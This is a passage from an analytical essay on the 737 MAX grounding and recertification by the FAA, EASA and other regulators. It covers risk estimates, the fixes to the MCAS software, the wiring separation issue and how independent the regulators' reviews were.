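Engineers in the FAA's Seattle office disagreed and recommended a grounding while the investigation continued because they saw similarities between the crashes, according to a 2023 inspector general report covered by NBC San Diego. One of them estimated that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what FAA guidelines allow. An FAA official said this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* dates the engineer's draft of this analysis to 12 March, the day Elwell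 said there was no basis for a grounding.

Because detailed flight data were lacking, the engineer never finished the analysis and managers did not review it, according to the inspector general's report as quoted by Airlinerwatch (2023). The analysis is therefore weak evidence of the true risk, but it suggests how much a second crash could change an expert's estimate. The December forecast implied a chance of less than 1% over the same 60 days for a fleet of 387 aircraft.

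A 25% chance over 60 days is about 0.5% a day. On that estimate, the FAA took a risk of roughly one in 200 by waiting from 12 to 13 March, and somewhat less because many aircraft were already on the ground. That risk might be tolerable for one day if decisive evidence is about to arrive, but the FAA could not know on 12 March that it would wait only a day.

The inspector general concluded that the FAA followed its usual process in waiting for detailed data, but called that process outdated, according to KTVZ (2023). The inspector general's report recommended, among other things, that the FAA document how it makes decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed.

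Boeing supplied some of the evidence that changed the FAA's mind. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing staff showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two aircraft overlaid. They also told him that investigators had found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were retracted. MCAS operates only when the flaps are up, so this made a common cause more plausible. Bahrami told congressional investigators that he then walked to Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet".

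Nobody had read the flight recorders when the FAA issued its order either. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), found only "some similarities" that justified investigating a possible shared cause. This was better evidence than EASA had cited the day before, since it included physical evidence from the crash site. But the FAA had not established the cause of the crash, and its reasoning was now fairly close to that of the authorities it had declined to follow.

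### The case for acting on the similarity

At the time, EASA reasoned that the FAA had responded to the first crash by changing the pilots' procedures, and then another fatal accident had happened. EASA could not exclude similar causes, so it said further action might be necessary. Its 2021 report made a stronger claim, that technical evidence that the causes were similar had prompted the decision.

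The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash on the grounds that crews now knew how to stop MCAS. If the second crash had the same cause, that knowledge had not been enough to prevent it. Ethiopian Airlines' chief executive, Tewolde GebreMariam, said that the airline's pilots had received the additional training and that the similarities with Lion Air were "substantial". An authority that waited for proof of a common cause would have been relying on procedures for stopping MCAS that were already in doubt.

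The FAA's own notice to foreign regulators strengthened this argument. In it, the FAA said that Boeing was redesigning MCAS to reduce reliance on actions that pilots must remember, and that the FAA meant to require the change within weeks. The FAA presumably meant this to be reassuring, but a cautious reader could reasonably ask why passengers should fly on the old software when the FAA had already decided to replace it.

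A foreign authority also has less to gain by waiting. EASA cited its lack of direct access to the investigation as one of its reasons for acting. The FAA had people at the site and direct contact with Boeing, so it might learn something new each day, whereas most other authorities would have been waiting for the FAA to share what it learned.

Elwell was probably right that the other authorities had not supplied him with data, but most of them did not claim to have any. The FAA was asking for evidence that the aircraft was unsafe, while EASA and the British authority wanted assurance that it was safe. A regulator following the FAA's standard may do nothing until a third aircraft crashes, while one following EASA's could ground almost any aircraft after an unexplained accident. The FAA's approach was at least defensible after one accident with a known trigger and a plausible remedy, but the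 case for EASA's was much stronger after a second accident that the remedy might have failed to prevent.

The number of groundings was not strong evidence in itself, because the about 40 countries that had acted by 13 March relied mostly on the same few public facts, and some were clearly responding to one another. The Canadian airline Sunwing stopped flying its four aircraft for "commercial reasons unrelated to safety", including other countries' airspace bans.

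Some authorities could also ground the aircraft with little disruption. Once Singapore had grounded its own airline's aircraft, Australia's ban affected only Fiji Airways. China gave up far more capacity, but it may have had motives besides safety. Chad Ohlandt, an engineer at the research organisation Rand, told Palazzo and Whitley that China wanted its regulator to be seen as a "gold standard" like the FAA. Even if he is right, that does not weaken China's safety argument.

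### How unlikely were two crashes?

On 11 March, a regulator could have estimated how many flights the MAX had made without any data from Ethiopia. Airlines had been flying it since 22 May 2017, and by March 2019 the fleet was making about 8,600 flights a week. If the fleet had grown steadily over those 94 weeks, the total would be about 400,000 flights. Rounding up to 500,000 favors the aircraft, because more flights imply a lower crash rate.

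Suppose that an ordinary modern airliner has 0.2 fatal accidents per million flights, an assumed round figure. The MAX should then have had 0.1 fatal accidents by March 2019. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible number:

- no accidents: e^(−0.1), or about 90.5%
- exactly one accident: 0.1 × e^(−0.1), or about 9.0%
- two or more accidents: the remainder, or about 0.5%

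One crash would have been unlucky but not very unusual, whereas only about one in 200 aircraft types with this much flying would have two by chance. That figure depends on the assumed crash rate. If the normal rate were five times higher, at one crash per million flights, the chance of two or more would be about 9%.

This 0.5% is the chance of seeing two crashes if the aircraft was ordinary, not the probability that the MAX was safe. To estimate that probability, a regulator also has to consider how common dangerous designs are. For example, one new type in 100 might have a hidden fault that raises its accident rate to 4 per million flights. An aircraft type with the fault would have about a 59% chance of two or more crashes in 500,000 flights. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a type with two crashes has the fault would rise from 1% to about 56%. These inputs are invented, and the rate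 of 4 per million is chosen to match what happened to the MAX, but the example shows how a regulator could start out confident in an aircraft and reasonably ground it after a second crash.

The calculation also makes two crashes look more surprising than they are, because people only do it for aircraft types that have already crashed twice. If 20 new types each made 500,000 flights at the normal accident rate, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one would have two fatal accidents.

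Above all, the calculation cannot identify the cause of the accidents. It would give the same result if a bomb had destroyed one aircraft and the other had hit a mountain in fog. A high accident rate could come from poor maintenance or training at the airlines that bought the aircraft first, as well as from a design fault. The flight paths and the position of the flaps suggested that MCAS was involved. An authority could justify a temporary grounding without knowing the cause, but it would need to know much more to decide what Boeing had to change.

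## Setting conditions and organising an independent review

On 1 April 2019, three weeks after the Ethiopian crash, EASA wrote to the FAA to set out what it meant to do before letting the MAX fly again. That September its executive director, Patrick Ky, presented four conditions to the European Parliament's transport committee, according to the BBC's *Europe will not accept US verdict on 737 Max safety*:

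1. EASA approves Boeing's design changes itself, with "no delegation" to the FAA.
2. EASA completes an additional, broader review of the design.
3. EASA is satisfied that it sufficiently understands both accidents.
4. Flight crews have had adequate training.

The Irish Times' *European agency's demands on Boeing signal rift among regulators*, from May, gives the first condition more fully, saying that EASA had to mandate the changes as well as approve them. Approval only permits airlines to install a change, and Boeing was still describing its changes as "safety enhancements".

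The first condition covered three changes Boeing was already working on: a repair to the alert that warns when angle-of-attack sensors disagree, new MCAS software and revised pilot training. EASA had to establish that the changed parts complied with its rules and did not make the aircraft unsafe.

The second condition concerned weaknesses like those of MCAS that might exist elsewhere in the aircraft. Bloomberg's *EU pledges in-depth review of Boeing Max before approving return* (2019) reported that Ky, in a letter of 27 May, told members of the European Parliament that EASA would examine the whole flight-control system, including the displays, alerts, air-data systems and autopilot. EASA planned to pay special attention to cases where Boeing had counted on the pilots to limit the effects of a failure. But it would deal with any problems through its ordinary process for aircraft already in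 service, in which a regulator orders a correction when it finds an unsafe condition, so a lesser shortcoming would not necessarily keep the fleet grounded.

The word "sufficiently" in the third condition mattered because EASA approved the aircraft in January 2021, before Ethiopia's investigators had finished their inquiry. The investigators had invited EASA to take part, and an EASA officer joined them for the reading of the flight recorders in Paris and the first analysis in Addis Ababa. EASA decided that the interim report of March 2020 explained the technical circumstances well enough for its purposes. This seems reasonable, since a stricter condition would have made the aircraft's return depend on the investigators' timetable.

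Ky promised that the training requirements would be "defined by us and us only", but he also said that it would not make sense for them to differ between Europe, the US and the rest of the world, according to AINonline's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019). EASA evidently cared more about setting the requirements itself than about making them different.

Canada drew up a similar list in April 2019. Transport Canada officials told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities that the list covered pilot workload, the integrity and architecture of the flight controls, Boeing's safety assessments, and crew procedures and training.

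Boeing could not know in advance exactly what would count as "sufficient" or "adequate". EASA alone would decide, and it widened its review as it went along. This was hard on a manufacturer with a grounded fleet, but EASA had just learned that its earlier list of subjects to review left out the most dangerous one, so it had good reason not to fix the next list too early.

### What "no delegation" changed

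EASA used "delegation" to mean leaving findings to the FAA, not the FAA's practice of leaving them to Boeing employees. EASA would now make its own findings on every change Boeing proposed, which it had not done in its first validation.

EASA's engineers worked directly with Boeing. By September 2019 they were holding two or three online meetings a week with the company and had reviewed more than 500 documents and actions, AINonline reported. At the end of May EASA had sent over its flight and simulator requirements, with 70 test points that included sensor failures, a runaway stabilizer and flight without MCAS. Simulator sessions followed in June and July. EASA also audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplies the flight control computer.

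The accidents gave EASA grounds to check MCAS under the US-EU procedures. The broader design review departed further from usual practice because it reopened safety-critical areas that the bilateral agreement had left to the FAA. Ky admitted that EASA's demand for this review was "not very popular with our American colleagues".

According to FAA (2020), the agency similarly made all compliance findings on the changes to MCAS and the display software itself, instead of delegating any to Boeing. The original MCAS had been approved because the FAA relied on Boeing and EASA relied on the FAA, and both kinds of reliance were much weaker for this project.

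Neither agency repeated all the underlying work. The FAA conducted about 50 hours of its own flight or simulator tests and analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's. Ky acknowledged that even in Europe, EASA's staff of 800 could not examine in detail every software analysis by companies such as Airbus, but said the agency had to see and validate everything critical to safety.

### The panel that examined the FAA's work

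The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which criticised the Changed Product Rule, was separate from the reviews that cleared the MAX to fly. The FAA set it up to examine how the original flight control system had been certified, and said the panel was not meant to inform the decision on returning the aircraft to service.

Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, led the panel. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The FAA members had not worked on certifying the MAX. The panel met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents and data held by Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, as the panel was called, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* on 11 October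 2019.

The panel found that MCAS had changed during development from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. Boeing first designed it for tight, high-speed turns, then modified it to counter the nose's tendency to rise at low speeds. Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessments as the design changed. The documents it gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a single, complete function, so an FAA engineer reading them would have had trouble seeing what the whole system could do.

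The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the findings to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key technical aspects of the project. The panel also heard of signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the panel considered that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged.

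During certification, information about MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual for crews, so the FAA board that assessed training was not fully aware of the function. This helps explain why the FAA's training report left out MCAS when Brazil's included it.

The panel made 12 main recommendations, which did not require agreement among its members. They included:

- earlier FAA involvement in projects, with a way to revisit safety findings when a design changes
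- enough experienced FAA engineers that staffing does not determine what the agency delegates
- open lines of communication between Boeing's delegates and the FAA, without fear of punishment
- more human-factors specialists, who study how people and machines interact
- a review of how the FAA handles risk after a fatal accident, and fuller sharing of safety information with other countries.

The panel also wanted the FAA to re-examine whether the MAX complied with the rule on demonstrating stalls. Transport Canada's May 2017 concern paper had been about the same rule.

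These findings deserve some trust because the panel saw Boeing's records and included both critics and partners of the FAA. But the FAA had commissioned the review and set its scope, and the panel had little time. The panel also could not judge whether the design was suitable for maintenance, because none of its members had the expertise.

The findings helped foreign regulators mainly by showing where the FAA's original work was weak. They could not establish whether Boeing's new software was safe, and they did not show that other countries' systems were immune to the same failure. Ky told the European Parliament that a similar situation "would not happen in our system", and Robinson, of Transport Canada, was similarly confident about Canada's. There was little evidence for this, because their own agencies' validations had also let MCAS through, although neither agency was Boeing's home regulator.

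### The team that coordinated the return

The FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and ANAC coordinated their work on the MAX's return to service, including an unusually thorough set of repeat checks, through the Certification Management Team, a standing group of the four authorities. The group dates from a meeting in Washington in September 2014 and a charter signed a year later, and its original purpose was to reduce such checks. According to its *Collaboration Strategy 2025-2030* (2024), the first strategy, in 2016, encouraged members to reduce and eventually eliminate their technical involvement in validating each other's products. The 2024 revision keeps that aim.

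The group's rules are in a document by the Certification Management Team (2020). The heads of certification or standards at the four authorities chair the group jointly, and a secretariat supervises permanent technical groups and temporary teams for specific tasks. These groups and teams work on problems common to all four authorities, such as different interpretations of the same rule. Two authorities that disagree over a particular aircraft must handle the dispute themselves, but they can refer it upwards if they cannot settle it or if it affects the others.

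These rules do not let the group approve an aircraft or overrule a member. During the return, it gave the authorities a place to compare findings and press the FAA for changes together. ANAC (2020) described the members as jointly discussing with the FAA what the return would require. This benefited Boeing, which could otherwise have faced four incompatible sets of demands. It also helped the smaller authorities, since the FAA would find it harder to dismiss a concern that EASA and Transport Canada shared.

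Each authority still conducted its own review and decided for its own territory. Robinson told MPs that the collaboration had produced considerable "convergence", but that Canada had reached different conclusions in a few areas.

### Staff and hours

About 20 EASA experts worked on the MAX over about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If all of them had worked on it full-time, at 1,600 hours a year each, the total would be about 53,000 hours. Transport Canada worked "well over 15,000 review hours" (*Government of Canada introduces additional requirements*, 2021), equivalent to five or six people working full-time for 20 months. ANAC used about 20 engineers and pilots. The FAA reported more than 60,000 hours of work and more than 40 staff.

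Few other regulators could have done this. One indication is that the same four are the only members of CATA (Certification Authorities for Transport Airplanes), a technical group under the Certification Management Team for authorities with primary responsibility for the design of large aircraft. ICAO has 193 member states, and EASA does this work for about 30 of them, which leaves roughly 160 separate authorities, of which four is about 2.5%. Adding China, Japan, Britain and a few others with relevant experience might bring the number to ten, or about 6%. This estimate uses experience with large aircraft as a rough proxy for having the right staff.

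A country that builds no airliners would probably find it harder to recruit test pilots and flight-control engineers, and to give them enough projects to keep their skills current, than to pay for their work. At an assumed $200,000 per expert per year, even 33 person-years of work would cost less than $7 million, well below the price of one new MAX.

Boeing's engineers also had limited time. If all 160 authorities had asked for two or three meetings a week, the engineers would have had about 400 a week to attend. Hart acknowledged that even the joint panel's questions took people away from work on returning the plane to service.

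A small state can instead share a regulator, as EASA's member countries do, or follow the authorities that did their own reviews and look closely at the points where those authorities disagree. The FAA also tried to involve other countries, and its head told Congress that the agency had met more than 50 foreign aviation officials in September 2019 (Dickson, in *Statement of Stephen M. Dickson*). A briefing from the home regulator is useful, but an official without specialist staff can do little to check it.

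### How independent the reviews were

EASA maintained that it had kept "full technical independence" throughout, although it used Boeing's data and, for many tests, Boeing's engineering simulator. Whether the claim is true depends on whether "independence" refers to the decision, the analysis or the evidence.

The FAA accepted that each country would decide for itself when the MAX could return. The other three authorities could keep the aircraft grounded without the FAA's permission and take as long as they needed. Ky refused to give the European Parliament a return date, noting that in April the FAA had expected a return in May and that the date had then slipped month after month. In 2017, by contrast, Transport Canada had approved the MAX with questions still open so as not to delay deliveries.

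EASA and Transport Canada did largely independent analyses. They chose their own questions, used their own specialists and did not always agree with the FAA. But the four authorities talked to each other constantly, so their agreement was weaker evidence than four separate opinions would have been. EASA also relied partly on the other authorities' tests to assess one failure, because the pandemic had limited its test pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish its own tests after the aircraft returned to service.

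The evidence was much less independent. According to the FAA, all the authorities "reviewed identical data from Boeing". As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 5% chance that Boeing's data omit a hazard, and that a regulator with complete data would still overlook it 20% of the time. One regulator would then miss the hazard about 24% of the time, while four working separately would all miss it about 5.2% of the time. A fifth would add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the data they share.

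Regulators could partly get around this by producing their own evidence. A flight test in a Boeing-owned aircraft is fairly good independent evidence if the regulator chooses the manoeuvres and its own pilots fly them, because the aircraft will behave the same way whoever owns it. A simulator, however, calculates the aircraft's behaviour from a model, and if the model is wrong, a European pilot will get the same wrong answer as an American one. The joint panel had questioned how consistently the FAA applied its requirements for matching engineering simulators to the real aircraft. But regulators could hardly avoid using simulators, because some failures are too dangerous to try in flight.

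Even so, when EASA's pilots flew some of the failure scenarios themselves in Boeing's simulator, the results did not always match those in Boeing's documents.

The best evidence from outside Boeing was the wreckage and flight recorders of the two crashed aircraft, which showed in detail how MCAS had failed. Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators controlled this evidence. For faults that had not yet caused an accident, regulators had to work from Boeing's records or try to trigger the failures themselves.

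## Checking the design again

Nobody had properly flagged MCAS to EASA during the first validation, so the agency's engineers first had to work out why the MAX had the system.

### Whether the aircraft needed MCAS

EASA's flight tests showed that the aircraft could fly and land safely without MCAS but needed it to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control. This ruled out the simplest repair, which would have been to remove MCAS.

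The FAA described the shortfall mainly as a problem with how the controls feel to the pilot. Near a stall or in a tight turn, the MAX's engines make the control column lighter to pull than the rules allow, so MCAS moves the stabilizer to make the column feel heavier. The FAA tested stalls with and without MCAS and found the aircraft's basic stall behaviour acceptable either way, which suggests that the problem lay mostly in the control forces. Boeing could have replaced MCAS with a comparable system but did not propose one.

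The MAX did not need MCAS to stay in the air, which made the repair easier. Boeing could design MCAS to shut down when its data looked doubtful. If the plane had needed MCAS, switching it off whenever the sensors disagreed would have created a new danger.

### Every route to a nose-down command

EASA then looked for what could make MCAS push the nose down by mistake. It soon widened the search to every possible cause of an unwanted nose-down command, because the stabilizer responds to an electrical signal whatever its source. A false sensor reading can lead MCAS to send such a signal. A fault inside a flight control computer can produce one without MCAS, and a short circuit in the wiring can do so without the computers.

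Boeing and the FAA found the computer fault while reviewing a new safety analysis of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS. Unlike in the original certification, Boeing combined the analysis in one document so that the FAA could trace a failure from one system to the next without using Boeing's design software.

A fault in a single integrated circuit could cause a runaway. The FAA considered such a fault extremely remote, but a crew would have had to react promptly to survive it. In *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates*, Boeing described a theoretical combination of faults that had never occurred in 200 million hours of 737 flying. EASA and the FAA still wanted the design to stop the runaway without relying on a quick response from the pilots.

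### The corrected software

With the new software, each of the two flight control computers receives readings from both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS and the rest of the speed trim system until the end of the flight, and a warning light comes on.

This would have disabled MCAS on both accident flights. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The crews would still have had to deal with the stick shaker and conflicting airspeed readings.

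Boeing could not set the threshold much closer to zero, because two working sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage do not always give the same reading. An error of 4 degrees can therefore go undetected by the comparison. As a further filter, the software takes the median of the two current readings and the value it used last. If it last used 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3.2 and 8, it uses 3.2. This works well against a faulty signal that swings back and forth, but a small, steady error can still affect the result.

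Boeing also limited the damage that a false activation could do. MCAS can now move the stabilizer nose-down by at most 2.5 degrees each time the aircraft reaches a high angle of attack, and it cannot start again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. Under the old design, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilots released their trim switches. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes. If repeated activations add up, a final limit disables MCAS while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

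MCAS can still run on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure, such as a broken wire, in the other sensor's circuit. The software then ignores the failed sensor. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one limited activation. This reasoning is sound but limited, and the choice is slightly surprising because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

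Boeing made the two computers check each other for internal faults by having both calculate the trim command from the same data. If one computer's output differs from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the computer that detected the difference takes over and blocks the faulty one's commands. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a runaway at that speed would move it only about a quarter of a degree in the second before the other computer took over.

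This check cannot detect a false sensor reading, because both computers would calculate the same wrong answer from it. Comparing the two sensors protects against that. The computers can also disagree when neither is faulty. During Boeing's development flights, a warning light came on because the computers were working from slightly different inputs, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

EASA concluded that no single failure in the flight control system or its sensors could now cause a runaway like those in the accidents. Crews would still have to handle some less likely runaways, so EASA also reviewed Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react.

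### Audits at Boeing and Collins

Tests cannot prove that flight software is correct in every situation, because there are too many combinations of inputs to try. So regulators also look for development assurance, which is evidence that engineers specified what the software should do, built it to that specification and checked the result at each stage.

After EASA found weaknesses in Boeing's development assurance and safety assessments, Boeing introduced model-based techniques for development assurance and brought its safety assessments into line with accepted industry methods. EASA then audited Boeing and its supplier Collins to see whether they were applying these processes correctly. It needed to check both companies because a requirement can change or disappear as it passes from one to the other. According to the FAA, Boeing showed that it could trace requirements from the aircraft's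 design down to the supplier's software and back.

If a manufacturer specifies that MCAS should act on data from one sensor, its supplier can implement that requirement perfectly and pass the audit. Engineers have to use the safety assessment to find out whether the requirement itself is dangerous.

### Failure classes and the evidence they require

In a safety assessment, engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people aboard. The rating determines how rare the manufacturer must show the failure to be.

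The table gives the approximate limits for the three most serious classes. The last column applies them to the fleet in the FAA's December 2018 forecast, 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years. At an assumed 3,000 hours per aircraft per year, that comes to about 430 million flight hours.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Limit per flight hour | Failures allowed over the fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|
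| Major | Reduced control or backup, or more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) | About 4,300 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, possibly with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) | About 43 |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | About 0.4 |

Under the European guidance, as summarized by Sassofia (2024), a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning it is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type.

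After redesigning MCAS for low speeds in March 2016, Boeing used a simulator to reevaluate a false MCAS activation in normal flight and kept its "major" rating. According to the NTSB, Boeing then had to show only that the systems supporting MCAS met the standard for a major failure.

Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and one such reading is enough to activate MCAS. False activations then occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. This just meets the limit for a major failure, and Boeing could support that rate with data on the sensor's reliability. But the rate is 100 times too high for a hazardous failure and 10,000 times too high for a catastrophic one. Boeing could hardly make a sensor 10,000 times more reliable, so a catastrophic rating would have forced it to change the design.

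The class also affects which designs are acceptable. In the guidance that Boeing used for the MAX, the FAA (1988) advised that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. Engineers also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless they could show that the combination was extremely improbable. A design in which one faulty sensor could lead to a catastrophe would not meet this standard, even if the sensor almost never failed.

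*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned analysis on the US Senate Commerce Committee's website, argues that the original MCAS broke the rules anyway, because a separate rule on flight controls requires an aircraft to remain safe after any single failure without exceptional skill or strength from the pilot. The argument is persuasive in hindsight, but Boeing believed that an ordinary pilot could easily counter a false activation. If that had been true, the design would probably have satisfied this rule too.

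Now suppose that MCAS activates only if both sensors give similar false readings during the same one-hour flight. If the sensors fail independently, the probability is:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

This is ten times better than the catastrophic limit. But suppose that one false reading in 100 has a cause that affects both sensors, such as a workshop that miscalibrates both in the same way. Joint failures then occur at a rate of at least:

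10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷

The second sensor reduces false activations by a factor of 100, not 100,000, leaving their rate 100 times above the limit for catastrophic failures. To meet that limit, Boeing would have to show that shared causes account for fewer than about one false reading in 11,000. It could not show this by testing sensors one at a time, however many it tested.

Hidden failures also weaken the protection a second sensor provides. If inspections every 1,000 hours are the only way to find a failed sensor, the other has much longer to fail as well, and the rate of joint failures rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁷ per hour even if the sensors are independent. The new software avoids much of this problem by comparing the sensors during flight. EASA also required new maintenance checks for several hidden failures elsewhere in the flight control system.

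### The wires that ran too close together

In a common-mode analysis, engineers search for single events that could defeat several protections at once. For example, two wires may be separate on a circuit diagram but run side by side in the aircraft, where damage to one can affect the other.

On the MAX, this analysis revealed a danger unrelated to MCAS. A power wire ran too close to the two wires that command the stabilizer to move up or down. If current jumped from the power wire to a command wire, the stabilizer could travel to its nose-up or nose-down limit. An FAA engineer interviewed for *FAA faces dilemma over 737 Max wiring flaw that Boeing missed* (Gates, 2020) said the current could also bypass the cockpit cutout switches.

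The FAA introduced the rule on wire separation in 2007. It applied to the MAX but not to the previous 737 generation, which had the same wiring. Boeing, the FAA and EASA all overlooked this during the original certification. EASA later acknowledged that the certification should have eliminated the risk.

Boeing seems to have found the fault before any regulator did. According to CBS News' *FAA Checking Potentially 'Catastrophic' Issue With 737 Max Wiring* (2020), the FAA had asked the company to audit internally how it had rated the dangers of key systems, given new assumptions about pilots' response times. Boeing redid its safety analysis, identified about a dozen places where wires ran too close together, and told the FAA. EASA attributes the discovery to its own review of the common-mode analysis, though its engineers may just have found the same problem there.

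Boeing argued against moving the wires. Earlier 737s had flown 205 million hours with this wiring and had 16 wiring failures, none of the dangerous kind. Boeing also warned that rerouting wires in almost 800 finished aircraft could damage the insulation and cause the short circuits the change was meant to prevent.

The flying record was reassuring, but it was too short to show that the risk was below the limit for catastrophic failures. If a random failure has never happened in 205 million hours, its true rate could still be about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 15 times the limit, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Boeing would have needed about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate compliance from the flying record alone, so it had to rely on other evidence too.

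Its warning about damaged insulation was harder to dismiss, and some people within the FAA shared the concern. A person familiar with the agency's thinking told Gates that the FAA was unlikely to require changes to the more than 6,000 older 737s, where disturbing the wires would probably be riskier than leaving them alone. But the MAX's wiring broke a rule that applied to that aircraft, and the fleet was already grounded.

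EASA wanted Boeing to fix the MAX's wiring before the plane returned to service, while Boeing and the FAA considered the repair less urgent and might have let it wait for scheduled maintenance, according to AVweb's *FAA, EASA Argue Over MAX Wiring Issue*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Nicholas Robinson of Transport Canada said that Canada had also raised concerns with the FAA. AviationPros' *FAA Poised to Require Electrical Wiring Fixes* (2020) reported that by March 2020, FAA managers and engineers had concluded that the wiring broke the rules, and that US officials were reluctant to defy foreign demands for a repair before the MAX returned.

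It is hard to tell how much difference this pressure made, because the FAA's technical staff had already told Boeing it had to fix the wiring. The pressure probably affected the timing more than the decision that a repair was necessary. Both the FAA and EASA required the change before the aircraft could carry passengers again, and Boeing's modification separated the wires in 12 areas.

The discovery also led EASA to check the wiring of the MAX's electronically controlled spoilers. It found the protections there acceptable.

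### Looking for similar mistakes elsewhere

In its extended review, EASA checked the hazard assessments for six systems and found no unsafe condition. But the assessments had enough shortcomings that Boeing agreed to improve its process and update several safety assessments from the original certification.

EASA also examined what the autopilot and automatic throttle would do with false data, and whether they might disconnect and leave the pilots with an aircraft that was hard to control. It was satisfied with most of what it found, but not with the minimum height for using the autopilot. This limit gives pilots room to recover if the autopilot malfunctions near the ground. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction in half a second. EASA did not think the evidence justified this, so it based the limit in its version of the flight manual on one second.

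Simulator tests also showed that the autopilot needed to handle the approach to a stall better. If it keeps trimming the nose up while speed falls, it can leave the pilots with an awkwardly trimmed aircraft when it disconnects. With the flaps down, the new software stops this trimming earlier. In some modes it also disconnects the autopilot one second after the stick shaker starts. The FAA described these changes as voluntary improvements by Boeing, unrelated to the accidents.

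The 737 MAX also had several known breaches of the rules on protecting aircraft systems from lightning and strong radio signals. EASA checked that none affected MCAS, then left them to its ordinary process for aircraft in service.

### The ban on certain precision approaches

EASA's review also led it to ban the MAX from a type of precision approach called Required Navigation Performance Authorisation Required (RNP AR). On these approaches, an aircraft follows a narrow path calculated by its navigation system, sometimes to avoid mountains or other obstacles near the airport. Airlines need specific permission to fly them.

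On an RNP AR approach, the crew have to know the aircraft's position, altitude and speed accurately throughout. EASA wanted to know how the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor, or of another sensor that measures the surrounding air, would affect that accuracy. Boeing had not done suitable simulator or flight tests of such failures for the original certification, so EASA ran several scenarios in a full flight simulator. The results did not fully support approval, and EASA prohibited these approaches in its version of the flight manual.

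In a safety directive to foreign airlines, EASA (2021) explained that the crew could be unable to keep the aircraft within the permitted distance of its path. This might be unsafe where the approach had been designed around terrain or obstacles, but could be harmless at an airport on open ground. EASA nevertheless banned all RNP AR approaches by the affected aircraft, including those flown by foreign airlines under its authorisation, instead of assessing each airport.

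This was a cautious decision, because EASA had not shown that a sensor failure would cause a crash. But it had asked for evidence that the approaches would remain safe after a failure, and what it received was not good enough. The ban also let EASA return the aircraft to service before it had a complete answer, since airlines could use other types of approach. In its January 2021 airworthiness directive, EASA kept the ban until the remaining compliance work was finished.

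### Unsafe conditions and weak processes

EASA based its conditions for the aircraft's return on whether a problem threatened passengers' immediate safety, not just on whether it broke a rule. The stabilizer wiring and the lightning protection both fell short of the rules, but EASA required only the wiring to be repaired before the return. It dealt with the unsafe items from its extended review, such as those affecting RNP AR approaches, by restricting how airlines could use the aircraft. It treated Boeing's poor hazard assessments as a weakness in the company's process, to be corrected later.

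Regulators often allow manufacturers to correct breaches after certification. Douglas Anderson, an FAA lawyer, wrote in an internal paper in 2015 that manufacturers usually did not have to correct them unless there was a clear safety problem. In 2011, the year the 787 was certified, 98 breaches were found in that aircraft alone, so grounding a fleet for every breach would be very disruptive. But Anderson also argued that the lack of consequences encouraged manufacturers to be careless, because developing a design is faster and cheaper when compliance is not a priority.

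EASA concluded that the problems in developing MCAS were not an isolated case. This gave it less reason to trust Boeing assessments that it had not checked. The conclusion does not mean that the MAX had other faults as dangerous, since a careless assessment can still reach the right answer.

Six systems are also too few to reveal much about a whole aircraft. Even if one system in ten had an unsafe condition, a random sample of six would miss every unsafe system about 53% of the time. But EASA concentrated on the flight controls and the functions connected with them, where an undiscovered mistake could do the most harm, rather than choosing systems at random.

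## Testing what pilots can handle

Boeing had rated a false MCAS activation as only a "major" failure because it assumed pilots would counter it in time. A small error in such an assumption can greatly affect safety. If the hypothetical sensor gives a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 100 then loses control, the aircraft will crash about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control.

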